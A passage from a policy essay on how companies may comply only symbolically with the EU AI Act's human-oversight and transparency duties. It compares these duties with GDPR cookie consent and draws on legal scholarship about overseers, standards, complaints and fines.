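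Companies may also choose overseers for convenience. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the overseer is often someone the company already had, including former senior staff who have returned as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how common this is. It also mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model, not overseeing a high-risk system, but staff with a long queue of credit scores to review may also be tempted to let AI do the work.

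Giving human overseers a more suitable task could help more than training them better. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the work of the law professor Melanie Fink, who argues that people are not very good at checking whether algorithmic outputs are accurate, but are better at listening to the person affected, who may have a right to a hearing anyway. On this view, a bank might get more from an employee who telephones refused applicants than from one who tries to recalculate their scores. The Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber is consistent with this, since the only driver who lost there was the one Uber said it had interviewed.

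### Who takes the blame

A company that relies on consent can say that the visitor agreed to the tracking. The visitor may lose some privacy but isn't disciplined for a wrong choice on a cookie banner, whereas an overseer who approves a wrong output can lose their job.

According to Leiden University, Fink is concerned that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the time or understanding to influence them. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation" and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief had also acknowledged that the system was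 wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Some lawyers see human oversight as an advantage because it provides a person who can take responsibility. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists this among the arguments for oversight, because software has no legal personality and cannot be liable. The argument is sound if the overseer could have prevented the harm, but much weaker if the overseer had 20 seconds per file. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long human oversight should last.

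The fines in Article 99 of the Act apply to providers, deployers and other organisations in the supply chain, so an employee who merely carries out oversight should not be fined. But an employer that has paid a fine can still discipline the employee whose name is on the approval. Logs make it easier to hold that employee responsible, unless they also record how many cases the employee had that day.

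### Who writes the working definition, and when

The advertising industry introduced its consent framework in 2018, but Europe's privacy authorities did not agree on a minimum standard for banners until 2023. By then, thousands of websites had bought software built to the industry's definition of consent. Under the AI Act, the official standard for human oversight might arrive a few months before the duty applies, and the Commission will have reviewed it first. Companies that want to comply would then have a better guide than a trade association's reading of the law.

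A bad official standard would also do more damage than a bad private one. The Belgian authority could reject the advertising framework because following it gave companies no legal protection. But a company that follows a flawed harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers until the Commission restricts or withdraws the reference to the standard, or an authority gathers enough evidence to rebut the presumption.

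The drafting is less open than the advertising industry's technical specifications were. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws on the standards committee's January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules prevented it from citing individual clauses of any main standard except the one on quality management. The paper also reports that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive vote in the public enquiry, with a target of late 2026. This skips the usual further vote, which saves months but removes a chance to correct a weak clause.

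### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a browser can test a cookie banner, but seeing the screen a human overseer uses requires a company login, and the screen does not show the overseer's workload.

Logs are the closest substitute. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium platform, distinguishes recording that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like. In its example, a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital might need to show what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation and whether the clinician had a real chance to intervene. A log with those details would be much better evidence than a consent string.

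However, deployers only have to keep their logs for six months unless another law requires longer. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the bank may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

Employees are the other source of information. An overseer who has 20 seconds for each file knows about that limit, which no web crawler could discover, and Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Website visitors could not report such problems because they did not know what happened to their data after they clicked. But employee reports are a slow way to learn about an entire market. Cookie banners improved partly because outsiders could measure them repeatedly and embarrass the worst offenders. Outsiders will mostly be unable to apply that pressure under Article 14, so bad practices are likely to last longer unless authorities publish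 their own results.

### Who can complain, and what a breach costs

The two laws give complainants different rights.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | A person whose data the company processes (Article 77) | Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act (Article 85) |
| What the authority owes the complainant | News of progress and the outcome, with access to a court if it stays silent for three months (Articles 77 and 78) | To take the complaint into account in its market surveillance (Article 85) |
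| Help from campaign groups | A non-profit body can act for the person, and member states may let it act without being asked (Article 80) | No equivalent article |
| Explanation of a decision | Meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions (Articles 13 to 15) | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (Article 86) |
| Maximum fine for the duties compared here | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 83) | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (Article 99) |

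Article 85 is broader in one respect, because a campaign group can complain in its own name without finding a victim. But the group still needs grounds for its complaint. Noyb could see the banners it objected to, but it would need a leak or information from an employee to learn how a bank oversees its scoring software. After complaining, it would also have weaker rights to find out what the authority did, unless national law strengthens them.

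Article 86 could help with the evidence. It lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human is involved in the decision. But the deployer must explain the *system's* role, so an employer could explain well how its software ranked a candidate without mentioning that the recruiter never opened the application.

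The GDPR's maximum fines are somewhat higher than the AI Act's for large companies and far higher for small ones. A bank with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €400 million under the GDPR and €300 million under the AI Act. For a small provider of recruitment software with €10 million in turnover, the maximums are €20 million and €300,000. Article 99 of the AI Act does not list Article 14 by name, but a provider is liable through Article 16, which obliges it to make its system meet the requirements. Authorities seldom impose the maximum, and most British websites fixed their banners after little more than a letter, so the chance of being checked probably matters more than the size of the maximum fine.

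The GDPR will also continue to apply to hiring and credit systems. A rejected applicant who suspects that a recruiter merely approved the software's ranking can complain under Article 77 of the GDPR, with a campaign group's help, that the decision was solely automated. For loans, consumer organisations may be able to bring collective actions, because Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the EU directive that governs them. The AI Act's weaker rights therefore leave less of a gap than the table suggests, although a GDPR complaint tests a person's involvement in a single decision, not the oversight of the whole system.

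Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* argues that American lawmakers have spent too much effort choosing between private and public litigation and too little designing better public enforcement. For Article 14, the quality of the authorities also seems to matter more than who may sue, because few applicants will ever know enough to bring a case.

### How employers came to define discrimination law

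The best-developed theory behind a pessimistic forecast comes from the socio-legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who asked why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises her answer and applies it to privacy.

In Edelman's account, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination at work but did not define it. Lawyers and personnel managers had to explain the law to employers, and they presented it mainly as a risk of being sued. Employers adopted policies, training courses, complaint procedures and diversity offices to reduce that risk. Disputes then moved into those structures, so an employee who suffered discrimination would first complain to a diversity officer on the employer's payroll. Employers also used the procedures to discourage claims or defend themselves in court.

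In the last stage, judges deferred to the structures employers had built. They first mentioned that a company had a complaints procedure, later treated the procedure as evidence that the company had not discriminated, and eventually accepted its existence as sufficient. Edelman calls the whole process "legal endogeneity", because the law takes its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to control. Those organisations achieve symbolic compliance, which means they have visible structures that signal obedience without serving the law's purpose.

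Vagueness was only part of the cause. In 1986 the US Supreme Court suggested that a good complaints procedure might protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made this a formal defence. Employers then had a vague goal and a clear procedure for showing that they had pursued it. Article 14 may soon offer the same combination, with "effective" oversight as the goal and a documented list of oversight functions as the procedure.

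Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance tools, and concluded that in privacy law, too, training courses, audits and paper trails were taking the place of protection. Waldman argues that the GDPR encouraged this by combining unclear duties such as "privacy by design" with requirements for records and impact assessments, which software can easily produce. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers and that this shift was still incomplete.

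The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued that the GDPR's vague terms become clear when read together with official guidance. Waldman replies that people under institutional pressure interpret the guidance too, and that companies can entrench their own reading before any court rules. Both were partly right about cookies. Authorities settled the question of the refuse button, as Kaminski's argument would predict, but they took more than four years, and in the meantime most websites acted much as Waldman expected.

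The last stage of Edelman's theory, in which judges defer to companies' symbolic compliance, fits the GDPR badly, however. European courts did not accept pre-ticked boxes as consent merely because a banner existed, and the Amsterdam appeal court did not accept Uber's two reviewers merely because the company had written instructions for them. In both areas, judges examined the substance of the measures companies had adopted. The theory explains well what companies build, but European judges have so far been less deferential than the American judges Edelman studied.

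That is not entirely reassuring about the AI Act, where deference could come much sooner. In Edelman's case, 22 years passed between the Civil Rights Act and the first Supreme Court decision that gave weight to employers' procedures. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity makes deference automatic once the Official Journal lists a standard. The presumption will spread good practice quickly if the standard requires real tests of overseers, but if documents are enough to meet it, companies will reach Edelman's final stage before any applicant has complained.

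### Oversight as a reason to trust bad software

Green objects that a duty of human oversight can make things worse even if companies take it seriously. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Those that called for "meaningful" oversight generally stated that people should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. Article 14 of the AI Act contains a similar list.

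Most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that people fail at these tasks, or that succeeding at them does not help. American judges, for instance, often override recommendations to release defendants, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so governments can adopt tools that would otherwise face more resistance. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

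In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that a judge's discretion will not fix a tool that is too unreliable or unfair to use alone. The list of concerns closely resembles Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias, since both make a person aware of a weakness but leave that person to deal with it.

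This argument is stronger against laws that allow an otherwise forbidden system if a human reviews it. The AI Act also requires providers to meet separate requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and even excellent oversight does not excuse a failure to meet them. Green's concern still applies to the public and to purchasing departments, who may take "human oversight" in a brochure as evidence that someone will catch the errors.

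Green would rely on "institutional oversight" instead of individual overseers. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act resembles the written justification, but it requires neither evidence that oversight works nor anyone's approval. Green's plan is easier to apply to a welfare agency than to a private bank, which has no electorate to consult, though the demand for evidence could apply to both.

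### The case for leaving the duty open

The strongest evidence against these theories comes from research on what happens inside companies. While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, Bamberger and Mulligan complained in *Privacy in Europe* that the debate was almost entirely about the text of laws and largely ignored how companies put them into practice. For their first study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom peers had named as leaders. These officers worked under laws that critics considered weak and confusing. Even Waldman, who is more pessimistic, describes the officers as filling the gaps in the law and thinking about privacy in terms of customers' trust.

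Bamberger and Mulligan then compared the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, using scores of interviews with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators (IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* (2016)). According to the publisher's summary of the resulting book, *Privacy on the Ground*, the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes instead of building privacy into daily practice.

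A plausible reason is that a company can give a detailed rule to a junior employee with a checklist. If the duty is open and the regulator might ask hard questions, the company needs someone senior enough to think about what the law is for and to argue with the product's designers. Under Article 14, a bank might appoint a head of AI oversight who can reduce workloads, plant errors to test reviewers, and withdraw a scoring system that staff cannot supervise. No standard could list everything such a person might notice. If the standard were very detailed, the bank might even decide it doesn't need the appointment.

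The evidence is limited because leaders chosen by their peers are likely to be better than average, and interviews capture what people believe they do. Waldman's earlier research found that engineers often worked with a narrower idea of privacy than their company's privacy officer and made decisions ad hoc, so the officer's expertise did not always shape the product. France's experience also favours precise rules, because its requirement that refusing be as easy as accepting helped to change banners that years of open-ended wording had not. Article 14 needs both precise rules, which may be better for buttons, and expert discretion, which may be better for workloads and error detection.

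Expertise also varies between organisations with the same duty. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* compares two American federal agencies that had to assess the privacy risks of radio-frequency identification tags and complied to very different degrees. It suggests three possible reasons: the status and independence of the agency's privacy expert, the experience and range of its privacy staff, and whether the agency had created an additional form of outside oversight. Two cases cannot prove which of these mattered, but they suggest that a single forecast for all banks or all employers would be unwise. An authority looking for weak oversight might start by asking whom the person in charge of it reports to.

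Raposo, by contrast, complains that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. At its strongest, this criticism explains symbolic compliance better than a lack of effort does. If no ordinary employee can reliably catch a sophisticated system's errors, even a conscientious company cannot provide effective oversight and can only produce documents. A company might also abandon a useful system and return to recruiters who skim CVs and have their own biases. It would then have no oversight duty to meet, but applicants would be no better off.

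Nannini and colleagues lend some support to the claim that the Act is demanding, concluding that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy its essential requirements. This may not be a flaw in the law, since the requirements may be right to keep such agents away from job and loan applications. Raposo and Green both argue from the premise that the law requires more of people than they can deliver, but they draw opposite conclusions. Tests of overseers could settle, system by system, whether the premise is true.

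### The first months of the disclosure duties

Article 50 provides the first evidence of how companies respond to a transparency duty under the AI Act. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of certain systems have had to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, and to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Euronews headline *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) is therefore broader than the duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover (Chen, 2026, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*), the same as for breaching the oversight duties.

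*AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that large platforms have already made visible changes. During 2026, YouTube made its AI labels more prominent and began to label some undisclosed photorealistic content automatically. Google added a panel called "How this ad was made", and Meta updated its "AI info" ad labels. It is unclear how much of this the law caused, since the platforms operate worldwide and had labels before August. But a few companies are deciding what millions of people will see, as the suppliers of consent software did under the GDPR.

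Small businesses seem to have paid less attention. *Tu chatbot de atención al cliente ya incumple la ley* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) says that most Spanish agencies and small firms set up their chatbots by pasting in a vendor's code and checking that it worked, without reading the Act. This is one person's impression, and the piece also says the chatbot duty falls on its readers as deployers, although Article 50 places it on providers. An agency that built its own bot on OpenAI's models could well be a provider, while a shop that installed a finished product probably is not. If vendors include the notice by default, the shop may comply without knowing about the law.

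Nobody seems to have measured compliance yet, or whether the labels have started to tire people. It is reasonable to fear a repeat of banner fatigue, but most labels do not interrupt anyone or require a click, so people are more likely to stop noticing them than to get annoyed. Companies also have a reason to label too much, because an unnecessary label costs almost nothing and a missing one could lead to a fine. An AI label tells viewers much less about an advertisement when 95% of advertisements carry one than when 5% do.

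Designers also face a familiar problem, because the "AI sparkles", the small star icons many products use for AI features, are not enough, as *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) explains. Machine-readable marks avoid the problem of tired readers because software reads them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that such watermarks make the writing worse. Just before the new duties began, *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* (Rudl, 2026) reported that many people welcomed labels and watermarks but that the approach had gaps.

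One of the four exemptions described in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) again creates a reason to use a nominal reviewer. Under Article 50(4), a publisher need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site that publishes 200 such articles a day could assign them all to one editor, who would have 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. The editor's approval would let the site publish the articles without AI labels, much as a clerk's approval lets a lender keep its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

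Outsiders can at least test part of Article 50 by opening a chatbot and looking for the notice. Researchers could easily repeat the 2018 study of cookie banners with chatbots in each member state, and could have results well before December 2027. The results would show how quickly a new notice spreads under the AI Act, but they would reveal much less about how a recruiter treats the candidates at the bottom of a ranking.
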